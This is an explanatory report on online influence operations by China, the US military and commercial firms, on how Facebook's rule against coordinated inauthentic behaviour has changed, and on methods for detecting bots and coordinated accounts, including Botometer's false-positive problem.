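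These networks post a great deal and attract little response. Shortly before the 2022 US midterm elections, Twitter released data on six networks it had removed, three connected to China and three to Iran. DiResta, who studied them at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that 84 percent of their 705,864 tweets received no likes. A few tweets did much better, and the most successful received 31,303 likes, replies and other reactions. These figures combine both countries' networks, but DiResta describes most Chinese operations over the past seven years in similar terms.

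This may be partly because the commentators in China have advantages that don't exist abroad. More than half of their posts go to government websites, which already have readers and are run by officials with no reason to remove the posts. A new account on an American platform has no followers, and the platform may suspend it before it gains any.

### The data-centre network

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a Chinese campaign against the construction of AI data centres in the United States, which it calls "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT in Chinese for short comments and cartoons in English, which fake accounts then posted on X. One set of cartoons used a real regional newspaper's reporting on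 a power-grid auction to argue that households were paying for data centres' electricity.

The same operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and tried to harass dissidents. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one dissident, Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li". The operators had ChatGPT edit their work reports, one of which recommended building believable, everyday personas on Facebook and using them to amplify each other, so OpenAI had unusually direct evidence of what the operators intended. It had less information about their audience, because the posts appeared on other companies' platforms, but it found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. A second Chinese network criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI rated it Category One on the Breakout Scale.

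On August 27, 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X gave no details of the accounts' reach, their ties to China or what the rest were doing.

Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched for the posts in data that Clemson keeps from accounts X has suspended. He used an unusual hashtag, "capacityauction", that was visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so X had probably found part of the network that OpenAI had already described.

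Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts. This slightly overstates the evidence, since people can read a post without reacting to it, and searching one hashtag may have missed some of the 200 accounts. But accounts that X suspended after two or three posts are unlikely to have had a large audience. X's announcement about the Chinese campaign received 3.2 million views and probably reached far more people than the campaign itself.

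### Effects on real opponents

OpenAI and X both have a stake in the debate. OpenAI needs new data centres to run its models, and Elon Musk, who controls X, also has an AI business that builds data centres. That doesn't make the companies' findings false. OpenAI acknowledged that its evidence pointed to a failed operation, and Ben Nimmo, who designed the Breakout Scale and now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already". But outsiders don't have the complete data they would need to check either company's account.

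Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities. It reports that investors and officials had begun to attribute that opposition to China before either company published its findings. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that two local organisations were "cells" working for the Chinese government. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, had annual revenue of about $200,000, in line with the previous decade. Both organisations denied the accusation, and O'Leary did not respond to requests for evidence.

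In Washington, the chairman of a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence, and *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. Some of the evidence in circulation had nothing to do with China. Examples in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) include a user in Poland and a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh.

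A disclosure that gives the number of accounts but not their audience is easy to misuse. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) claimed an effect, while X had described only an attempt. The Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* reports that the publisher of the *Southern Maryland Chronicle*, a local news site, had to deny any connection with the accounts because X had shown them sharing one of its articles. Neither case shows that the disclosures silenced anyone. In Utah, local opposition seems to have made O'Leary cut his project to a quarter of its original size despite his accusations.

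DiResta supports removing such networks even when they fail, because their accounts could gain credibility later. But she objects that X no longer lets independent researchers examine what it removes. Twitter used to give them the data, and the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. One described accounts that promoted American interests.

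### Covert accounts promoting American interests

In the summer of 2022 Twitter and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed accounts that had spent almost five years promoting pro-Western views in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arab world. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) analyses 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts, along with 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Some of the Twitter accounts belonged to an openly acknowledged US government programme, so these totals include more than the covert operation.

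The covert accounts used the same methods as Russian and Chinese operations. They had computer-generated faces, pretended to be independent news outlets and tried to start hashtag campaigns. In Central Asia they praised American aid and criticised Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Several groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which suggests automation.

The US military's covert accounts also drew little engagement. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the researchers suspect that some Facebook pages had bought theirs. But two videos reached hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook, one about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols and the other about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared their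 connection to the US military.

Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta listed the United States. Neither company named an organisation, and *Unheard Voice* describes the origin of the covert campaigns as unclear. Journalists later connected some of the accounts to the Pentagon.

### The campaign against China's vaccine

Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed a much more harmful use of fake accounts. From spring 2020 until mid-2021, US military personnel and contractors in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos online to discredit Chinese aid. Their posts called Chinese masks and test kits fake and told people not to trust a vaccine from the country where the virus originated. That vaccine, made by the Chinese company Sinovac, was the first to become available in the Philippines,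 in March 2021. The World Health Organization approved it, although it was less effective than the main American vaccines.

Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials. The campaign also spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where accounts told Muslims that Sinovac's vaccine contained pork gelatin, which the company denied. The American commander in the region wanted to counter Chinese influence, which was growing as Beijing offered vaccines to other countries while Washington prioritized Americans. China had also spread a baseless claim that an American soldier might have brought the virus to Wuhan. A senior officer told Reuters that the planners "weren't looking at this from a public health perspective".

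The accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail those who refused. The low vaccination rate could have had other causes. Sinovac's vaccine had been available for only about three months, and many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a controversy over one for dengue fever. Many also distrusted China because of its conduct in the South China Sea. If the campaign had worked as intended, people would have turned down the main vaccine available in the country at the time.

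At least six senior State Department officials objected to the operation early on, but a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed in 2019 let commanders bypass them. In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily identified the fake accounts. The military asked Facebook to leave the accounts up, arguing that many were used for counterterrorism. The campaign continued until the Biden administration ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging in spring 2021, though Reuters found some posts from after that order.

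### The Pentagon's response and later advertising

A senior defence official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine but gave no details. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that the military used social media to counter "malign influence attacks" and pointed to China's own disinformation about the pandemic. The defence official also said that an internal review, begun in late 2021, had uncovered the campaign and intensified after *Unheard Voice* appeared. The Pentagon has since rescinded parts of Esper's order. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats, and the rules restrict messages aimed at a country's general population.

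The Pentagon's main contractor, General Dynamics IT, has also changed how it finds an audience. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026), DiResta identifies seven news-style websites that the company advertises through Google, though she notes that this doesn't prove who controls their content. Posts from the sites' X accounts received more than 67 million views, apparently through paid promotion. A Spanish-language account called Entorno Diario, which criticised China's role in Latin America, averaged about 250,000 views a post, while its English counterpart averaged 18 views with similar material.

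DiResta checked 42 of Entorno Diario's articles and found that they mostly covered real events, with one major factual error. The slant came from which stories the site chose and how it framed them. Real people reacted to the posts, and many were suspicious. Some asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check particular claims, and one asked who was paying for the promotion. DiResta found only one user who correctly identified the US government as the source of funding. The sites disclose that funding in general terms but no longer mention the military, and their social media profiles don't mention it at all. Advertising gave the contractor the reach that the earlier fake accounts had lacked, but that reach isn't evidence that readers believed what they saw.

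### Scale and accountability

The Chinese and American totals are not directly comparable. The 448 million is an estimate of everything that Chinese commentators posted in a year, while the roughly 300,000 tweets in *Unheard Voice* are only those that Twitter found and chose to release. Even so, China's operation is probably much larger, because the two have different purposes. China's domestic programme uses local officials across the country to manage what its own people discuss. The US military is not allowed to aim propaganda at Americans, and Reuters found no evidence that it had done so.

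Exposure also had different consequences in the two countries. After an early draft of King and colleagues' paper attracted press coverage, the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's main paper, published an editorial defending "public opinion guidance" and claiming that Chinese society generally agreed it was necessary. King and colleagues treated the editorial as tacit confirmation of their findings and tested its claim against readers' comments. Of the commenters who expressed an opinion, 82 percent on the newspaper's own website supported the practice, but only 30 percent on Weibo did.

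In the United States, reporters obtained an official admission, and the Pentagon changed its rules. Yet in its audit, the Pentagon criticised General Dynamics IT for doing too little to hide where the fake accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to keep providing covert influence services to the military.

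## Facebook's policy against coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour punishes people for deceiving others about who is speaking, whether or not their posts are true. It applies equally to Russian trolls, Chinese contractors and the US military. Facebook introduced the rule in 2018 and has rewritten it several times since, mostly to limit it to networks that depend on false identities.

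### How the wording changed

Before the 2016 US election, the large platforms had no clear rules against influence operations and no teams formally responsible for stopping them. In April 2018 Facebook removed a set of Internet Research Agency accounts solely because the agency controlled them. By July it had a general term, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (CIB), that could apply to anyone. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and Douek, 2021) traces this history and cites an interview with Alex Stamos, Facebook's security chief at the time. He recalled that the company had planned to say "coordinated inauthentic activity" but preferred the abbreviation CIB to CIA.

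In December 2018 Facebook defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour as Pages or people acting together to deceive others about their identity or activities. (A Page is a public profile for an organisation, brand or public figure, which people manage from their personal accounts.) The policy ignores content. Nathaniel Gleicher, who led the work, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, a post announcing the October 2019 revision, that most of what these campaigns share isn't provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from real supporters.

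In 2019, Facebook revised its policy to separate a broad category, inauthentic behaviour, from a narrower one, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which "the use of fake accounts is central to the operation". Facebook might respond to the broad category by only issuing a warning or showing the posts to fewer people, but for the narrower one it removes every account and Page directly involved, including real people's accounts. It promised to take its broadest measures against foreign operations and against governments that target their own citizens, and to announce those measures immediately.

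A later revision narrowed the rule further by requiring that the operators also use adversarial methods, have a strategic objective and aim mainly to manipulate public debate. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, drops the last two conditions and refers to "false identities" instead of fake accounts. It still requires that the operators use adversarial methods "to evade detection or appear authentic".

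Suppose a company wants public support for a new port. It could have one employee run 100 accounts in the names of invented residents, or it could use a private chat to organise 100 real residents to post the same sentence at noon under their own names. The table shows how each version of the rule applies to both cases.

| Version | Main requirement | 100 invented residents | 100 real residents |
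|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Acting together to deceive others about identity or activities | Covered | Unclear, since they use their own names but hide the arrangement |
| 2019 | Fake accounts are central | Covered | Not covered |
| Later revision | Fake accounts are central, and the main aim is to manipulate public debate | Covered | Not covered |
| Present | False identities are central, and operators try to evade detection or appear authentic | Covered | Not covered |

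The versions differ more on borderline cases. The later revision would not have covered fake accounts that only sold diet pills, but the present text could. The broader rule on inauthentic behaviour now covers less. It used to forbid using inauthentic accounts or Pages to mislead people about how popular a post was or who controlled a Page, but the present text mentions neither.

### The teenagers working for Turning Point

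In 2020 Rally Forge, an American marketing firm, recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters and comment on Facebook. It was working for Turning Point, a conservative youth organisation, and for a group that supports trophy hunting. After the *Washington Post* reported on the scheme, Facebook investigated, banned Rally Forge and removed 202 Facebook accounts, 54 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts.

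*Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020) describes accounts with stock photographs that posed as right-leaning Americans and commented on articles from outlets such as Fox News and the *New York Times*. In 2018, some of them had posed as left-leaning. After Facebook's automated systems caught most of the fake accounts, the operators switched to what Facebook called "thinly veiled personas", which used slight variations of the operators' own names.

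Turning Point Action, the affiliate that had hired Rally Forge, denied wrongdoing and told CyberScoop that it worked hard to follow the platforms' rules. A more general defence is that political campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post in a coordinated way, as McGregor (2020) argued in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*

The 2019 rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour covered this case because of the false names. If each teenager had used a real account and not mentioned the job, the rule would probably not have applied, even though readers would have been just as misled about whether the comments were spontaneous. Personas with only slightly altered names were close to this boundary, since they hid very little from anyone who knew the writer.

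### The Daily Wire's Pages

The same problem arose with Pages promoting the Daily Wire, a conservative American website. In October 2019 Popular Information's *Facebook allows prominent right-wing website to break the rules* identified 14 Pages, with more than 8 million followers in total, that promoted only the Daily Wire's articles. Nearly all of them posted the same links at the same time with the same text, and none disclosed a connection to the site. One, The Angry Patriot, described its owner as "a frustrated American tired of the establishment". In September the 14 Pages collected about 1.27 million likes, comments and shares.

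Facebook investigated and replied that these were "real pages run by real people in the U.S." and broke no rules. Popular Information's *Keeping it "real"* then reported that the Daily Wire's parent company owned at least two of them. A month later, at least 23 pro-Trump pages with names such as "Ohio Supporters for President Donald J Trump" posted the same image within minutes of each other. Facebook again found no violation, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Says Anonymous Pages Posting Coordinated Pro-Trump Content Do Not Break Its Rules* (2019).

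Popular Information suspected political favouritism. In October 2018 Facebook had removed the activist Chris Metcalf's seven progressive Pages, which had 1.8 million followers, for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A former Facebook employee also told the newsletter that the company's head of public policy protected right-wing websites. The change in the rule may explain part of the difference in treatment, because Facebook removed Metcalf's Pages a year before it required fake accounts to be central. But it doesn't explain all of it, because in 2019 the broader rule still forbade using Pages to mislead people about "the identity, purpose, or origin" of whoever was behind them. That seems to cover The Angry Patriot, and Facebook's reply that real people ran the Pages didn't address it.

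In 2020, Facebook acted against a similar arrangement under a different rule. Five large Pages belonging to the publisher Mad World News had been posting Daily Wire links dozens of times a day. Facebook concluded that the two publishers had an undisclosed financial relationship, which broke its policy on paid content. It temporarily showed Mad World News's posts to fewer people and warned the Daily Wire, as Popular Information reported in *Facebook admits Ben Shapiro is breaking its rules*. A rule requiring publishers to disclose payment can therefore apply to real people who aren't covered by a rule about fake accounts.

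### Honduras and Azerbaijan

Facebook was slow to enforce the rule in Honduras, although there was little doubt that it applied. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at the company, found that staff of President Juan Orlando Hernández were boosting his posts with fake likes. They ran fake profiles and Pages that posed as businesses, organisations and ordinary Hondurans. Over six weeks in June and July 2018, 59,100 users liked the president's posts, and more than 78 percent of those users were not real people.

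Zhang alerted the teams responsible. She told TIME that Facebook took no action for nearly a year because it didn't consider Honduras a priority. The company announced the removal in July 2019 in Gleicher's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras* (2019). Zhang said that the operators "came back right afterwards" and that many of the accounts were still active when she left in September 2020. Facebook had fired her for poor performance, which she attributed to the time she spent addressing inauthentic activity. *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) describes the 7,800-word memo about such cases that she posted to colleagues on her last day.

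Zhang told a committee of the British Parliament in October 2021 that it was "highly unlikely" that Honduras or Azerbaijan would require Facebook to remove their own governments' networks, according to an extract published by Dean Russell, a committee member. The 2019 revision treated operations that a government runs against its own citizens as a separate and especially serious category. The current text no longer lists that category, although the general rule still covers such operations.

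In October 2020 Facebook removed a network in Azerbaijan that it linked to the ruling party's youth wing. The network had 589 Facebook accounts, 437 Instagram accounts and 7,665 Pages, or about 13 Pages for each Facebook account. Its operators, who appeared to work regular weekday shifts, used the Pages to comment on other people's posts, praising the government and criticising the opposition.

The operators mostly used their own real accounts to create Pages that looked like personal profiles, with false names and stock photographs, so on a strict reading fake accounts were hardly central to the operation. Facebook removed it anyway, and the later change to "false identities" fits this case much better. However, the Daily Wire's Pages also presented invented owners while real people managed them. Imitation profiles with false names are more blatantly deceptive than a page called The Angry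 Patriot, but this is a difference of degree.

### Douek's objection and Gleicher's defence

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies how platforms make rules, had argued in July 2020 that such differences were unavoidable. "Coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree," she wrote in *Slate*, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* She pointed out that little online content is completely authentic, since most people who post want the platform's software to promote them. Deciding how much coordination is too much is therefore a value judgement, and she expected people of all political views to exploit the ambiguity.

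Gleicher argues that if Facebook judged posts by their content, it would either leave most influence operations alone or remove opinions that real people are entitled to express. Judging behaviour, in his view, lets it remove a network without taking sides on what the network said. When he announced the Turning Point removal, he acknowledged that such campaigns blur "the line between healthy public debate and manipulation", and he called for a wider discussion of acceptable political advocacy. He and Douek argued about the term in a 2021 podcast (Patja, Douek and colleagues, *Coordinating Inauthentic Behavior With Facebook’s Head of Security Policy*), where he maintained that it describes a particularly troubling kind of influence operation.

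The requirement of a false identity addresses part of Douek's objection, because investigators can often establish whether a person exists. They must still decide how "central" the false identities are, which is where the Azerbaijani and Daily Wire cases differed. The requirement also excludes some harmful campaigns. According to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), a leaked internal Facebook report concluded that the company's emphasis on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people before the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Congress.

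Later that year Facebook introduced a separate rule against "coordinated social harm" by real users. It first used the rule against Querdenken, a German movement opposed to pandemic restrictions. François and Douek complain that the company defined neither "social" nor "harm". Because the rule doesn't depend on false identity, Facebook has to decide which real political movements are harmful, which Gleicher's approach was meant to avoid.

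### The cost to people who need a false name

Long before 2018, Facebook required people to use their real names. In June 2010 police in Alexandria, Egypt, beat a young man named Khaled Said to death. Wael Ghonim, an Egyptian who worked for Google, anonymously created a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said", which became a centre of protest against police brutality. That November, shortly before parliamentary elections, Facebook removed the page because its administrator used a pseudonym. It restored the page after an Egyptian woman living in the United States agreed to act as administrator under her own name. Two months later, activists used the page to help call the demonstrations that began the Egyptian revolution.

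Ghonim could have been arrested if he had used his real name, and the page survived only because someone abroad could safely take his place. The rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour wouldn't normally apply to a single pseudonymous administrator. But dissidents who share several invented names and hide their locations from the police are coordinating, using false identities and trying to evade detection. Whether the rule covers them depends on whether Meta thinks they are deceiving their audience about whom they represent.

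In October 2020 Facebook used the rule to remove 78 Facebook accounts, 45 Pages, 93 groups and 46 Instagram accounts that it linked to the Islamic Movement in Nigeria, a banned organisation. The network had campaigned for the release of the movement's imprisoned founder and criticised the army, the police and the ban. Its operators misled readers by using fake accounts to run what looked like independent news outlets. They may have had good reason not to publish under the movement's name, but the rule doesn't take into account why people hide their identity or what they post.

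### What takedown reports can show

In its announcements of removals, known as takedown reports, Facebook usually gives the number of accounts, Pages and groups removed, their follower counts, the money spent on advertising, the country of origin and a few sample posts. It sometimes names the organisation responsible. The reports are good evidence of what investigators found, and journalists and researchers have used them to study operations in countries that otherwise receive little attention.

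The number of Pages in a network is a poor guide to its reach. The Azerbaijani network's 7,665 Pages had about 33,000 followers, while a network linked to Myanmar's military had about 480,000 with only 15 Pages. Follower counts are also an incomplete measure, because the Azerbaijani Pages mostly commented on other people's posts, where readers could see the comments without following the Pages. However, Facebook found that most reactions to the comments came from within the network.

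The reports also don't show how common influence operations are. By August 2021 Facebook had disclosed 157 operations, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit 3, according to a public database cited by François and Douek, but the companies used different definitions. Twitter's archive included only operations that Twitter could attribute to a state, so the Turning Point network never appeared there. Spamouflage appeared in Google's and Twitter's disclosures but not in Facebook's reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

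A platform can also remove the same network as spam, which means counting it in a large total without describing it. François and Douek argue that this gives companies a reason to choose the label that suits them. A company can announce an influence operation to look vigilant or report spam to avoid questions. Governments that supply tips also have their own motives. France sent Facebook evidence of Russian disinformation in Africa while people associated with the French military were running their own fake accounts there.

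Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) attributes 53 of the networks Meta has removed since 2017 to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. These counts depend on where Meta looked and how it classified networks, as well as on how active each country was. Networks also vary in size, so Russia's 53 did not necessarily post more than China's 14.

### Who can check Meta's work in 2026

Facebook published monthly reports in 2020 and 2021, and promised that they would cover every network it had removed under the rule. Meta later moved to quarterly reports and now publishes one every six months, with editions in March and August 2026. The August edition covers coordinated inauthentic behaviour alongside fraud, terrorism, commercial spyware and the misuse of AI. Meta now promises to share its findings "whenever possible" and says the reports don't cover everything it does under its policy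 on inauthentic behaviour. It still publishes technical indicators, which other companies and researchers can use to look for the same operators elsewhere.

Outsiders have fewer ways than they once did to find networks that Meta hasn't disclosed. Popular Information used CrowdTangle, which Facebook owned, to show the Daily Wire's Pages publishing in unison. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms. Bruns (2024), in *Towards a New Typology for ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour’*, reports a talk by the media scholar Richard Rogers, who found that influence operations and large media organisations can leave the same pattern of activity. Without good data, outsiders will find it hard to tell them apart.

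Since October 2025, European law has also allowed researchers vetted by regulators to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to the public. The same month, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain even public data.

In the United States, many of the organisations that did this work have closed or shrunk. Stanford University cut back its Internet Observatory in 2024, after lawsuits and a congressional investigation that accused its researchers of helping the government to censor Americans. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed that December when Congress didn't renew its authority, and the department shut the successor office in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Critics of these units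 were reasonably concerned about officials privately pressing platforms over lawful speech, but the closures also removed people who investigated foreign fake accounts and gave platforms leads. In 2020, for example, a tip from the FBI led Facebook to one of the Internet Research Agency's later networks.

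## Detecting bots, from Botometer to the fox8 network

A platform can check an account's login records, phone number and internet address. Outside researchers usually have only the account's public profile and posts, so they look for patterns that distinguish software from people. The best-known tool for this is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It scores Twitter accounts by how closely they resemble known bots. Many studies have used these scores to count the bots in a political debate, and some probably counted a large number of people as bots.

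### How Botometer scores an account

Botometer is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The software collects up to 200 of an account's recent tweets and 100 tweets that mention it, then turns them into 1,150 measurements called features. These cover the account's profile (such as its age and the number of digits in its name), the accounts it interacts with, the retweet network around it, and the timing, language and emotional tone of its posts.

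The first training examples were about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. Earlier researchers had caught the bots with honeypots, decoy accounts of little interest to real people. The software used these examples to build 100 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about an account's features. The trees' combined vote gives a score between 0 and 1.

The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Botometer reached 0.95 on the honeypot data, but those bots were several years old. Four volunteers then helped label 3,000 recently active accounts by hand, and the AUC on these fell to 0.85. Training on both sets raised the AUC to 0.94.

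The new labels were uncertain, since pairs of labellers agreed on only 75 percent of the accounts they both labelled. Any bot that fooled the labellers would also have entered the training data as a human account.

To count bots, researchers must choose a threshold and treat every account that scores above it as a bot. Varol and colleagues chose the threshold that classified the most labelled accounts correctly. It wrongly flagged 15 percent of the people and missed 11 percent of the bots. The people it flagged included heavy retweeters, people whose posts came automatically from other services, and people who tweeted in several languages.

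The team then scored about 14 million English-language accounts that had posted at least once a day on average in late 2015. They estimated that between 9 and 15 percent were bots. The lower figure came from the classifier trained on the old honeypot bots and the higher one from the classifier trained only on the newer labels. Changing the training examples therefore raised the estimate from about 1.3 million bots to 2.1 million.

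### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 5 percent are bots, and a detector correctly classifies 90 percent of the bots and 90 percent of the people.

| | Flagged as bots | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| People | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flags, or 32 percent, are correct. People outnumber bots 19 to 1, so a small error rate among people produces more flags than a high success rate among bots. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 50 of the 9,500 people, about 0.5 percent.

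A researcher who simply counted the flags would report that 14 percent of accounts were bots, nearly three times the true share. If the error rates are known, there is a simple correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here that is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 5 percent. But error rates measured on one set of accounts rarely hold for another. In the 2017 study, a false positive rate of 15 percent would flag 15 percent of accounts even if none were bots, which is more than the lower estimate of 9 percent. The rate among ordinary accounts must have been lower than in the hand-labelled sample, probably because that sample drew equally from every part of the score range and so contained many ambiguous accounts. Nobody can correct the estimate without knowing how much lower the rate was.

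### Politicians who scored as bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that were mostly easy to identify as human or bot, including members of the German parliament and the US Congress, bots that mostly labelled themselves as such, and accounts from Botometer's own training data. They recorded the scores of 4,134 accounts daily for three months in 2019. They then resampled the data so that 15 percent of accounts were bots, and applied a threshold of 0.76 from a published study of German parties' followers.

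People owned 41 percent of the accounts above the threshold, and about 80 percent of the bots fell below it. When German politicians were the only human accounts in the sample, 76 percent of the accounts flagged as bots were human. Botometer's developers suggested that some of these politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the threshold and found that one had automated her account, which copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the other flagged politicians had barely tweeted.

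The scores were also unstable. About 27 percent of the self-declared bots crossed the threshold at least once during the three months, so a study's results could depend on the day researchers collected the data.

The bots Botometer missed are weaker evidence against it than the politicians it flagged, because many of those bots came from a catalogue of creative bots that don't behave like political spam. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that a later version performed better. They advise researchers to label a sample of the accounts they are studying by hand before trusting the scores. *Social Bots* (2023) gives similar advice and recommends repeating an analysis at several thresholds.

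*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) used every threshold from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale to identify bots among accounts that supported false claims about cancer. But a third of its 96,836 accounts had no score, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. Changing the threshold would not reveal whether bots were more common among these accounts.

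### The dispute between Musk and Twitter

In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. By July he was trying to withdraw, arguing that the company had understated its number of fake accounts. Twitter had told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of its "monetizable daily active users", the people who logged in on a given day and could see advertising. Its staff estimated this by reviewing random samples of accounts, with access to private data. Musk's lawyers used Botometer to argue that 33 percent of visible accounts were false or spam. Twitter replied that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's own account as a likely bot. Musk completed the purchase that October, before the case went to trial.

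The two sides were measuring different things. Twitter's total included people who read tweets without posting, while an outsider sees mainly the accounts that post. If 1,000 people use a platform on a given day, 300 of them post and 45 of those are spammers, then spammers are 4.5 percent of users but 15 percent of posters. Spam accounts and bots are also different groups, since people can send spam by hand and many bots are harmless. Legal definitions of a bot also differ.

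Other well-known figures are shares of something else. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite studies that estimated that bots posted 19 percent of tweets about the 2016 US election, made up 9.9 percent of German parties' followers and posted two-thirds of tweets linking to popular websites.

Even with an agreed definition, Botometer could not easily have settled the matter. Its standard score assumes that about half of all accounts are bots, and an adjusted version assumes 15 percent. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that moving the threshold for calling an account a bot has the same effect as changing this assumption. A researcher who expects many bots will choose a low threshold, which labels more accounts as bots.

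Checking accounts by hand can validate a bot score only if the check is independent of the score. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) quotes a study that examined its 15 top-ranked bots and counted 13 as correct because they had since been deleted, suspended or quarantined. This does not prove that the 13 were bots, because people also delete their accounts and Twitter suspended people as well as bots.

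### Finding accounts that act together

Scoring accounts one at a time is a poor way to find sockpuppets, because a person writes their posts. Investigators can instead look for accounts that behave too much alike. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a widely used method that can compare accounts by their shared retweets, links, hashtags or other traces.

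The method begins by listing how often each account shared each item. It then gives rare items more weight, because two accounts that share a viral video probably have no connection, while two that share an obscure article might. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) uses the weight ln(1 + N ÷ n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts, and three of them shared the following items once each:

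| Account | Viral video (shared by 500) | Obscure article (shared by 2) | Recipe (shared by 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 6.22 | 0 |
| B | 1.10 | 6.22 | 3.93 |
| C | 1.10 | 0 | 3.93 |

Each row is now a list of numbers, or vector, that represents an account. The method compares two accounts by their cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = Σ aⱼbⱼ ÷ (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ bⱼ²)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two accounts' weights for each item and adds the results. The bottom adjusts for how much each account shared, so a very active account doesn't score as similar to everyone. The score runs from 0, for accounts with nothing in common, to 1, for accounts that shared the same items in the same proportions.

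The result for A and B is 39.85 ÷ (6.31 × 7.44), or 0.85. B and C score 0.55, and A and C score 0.05. Without the weights, A–B and B–C would tie at 0.82, since each pair shared two items. The weights separate them because the article is much rarer than the recipe.

The investigator then keeps only the strongest links, here the one between A and B, and examines the clusters that remain. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5 percent of links and ignored accounts with fewer than ten retweets, because such accounts can look similar by chance. In tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, they found one cluster attacking the group and another supporting it.

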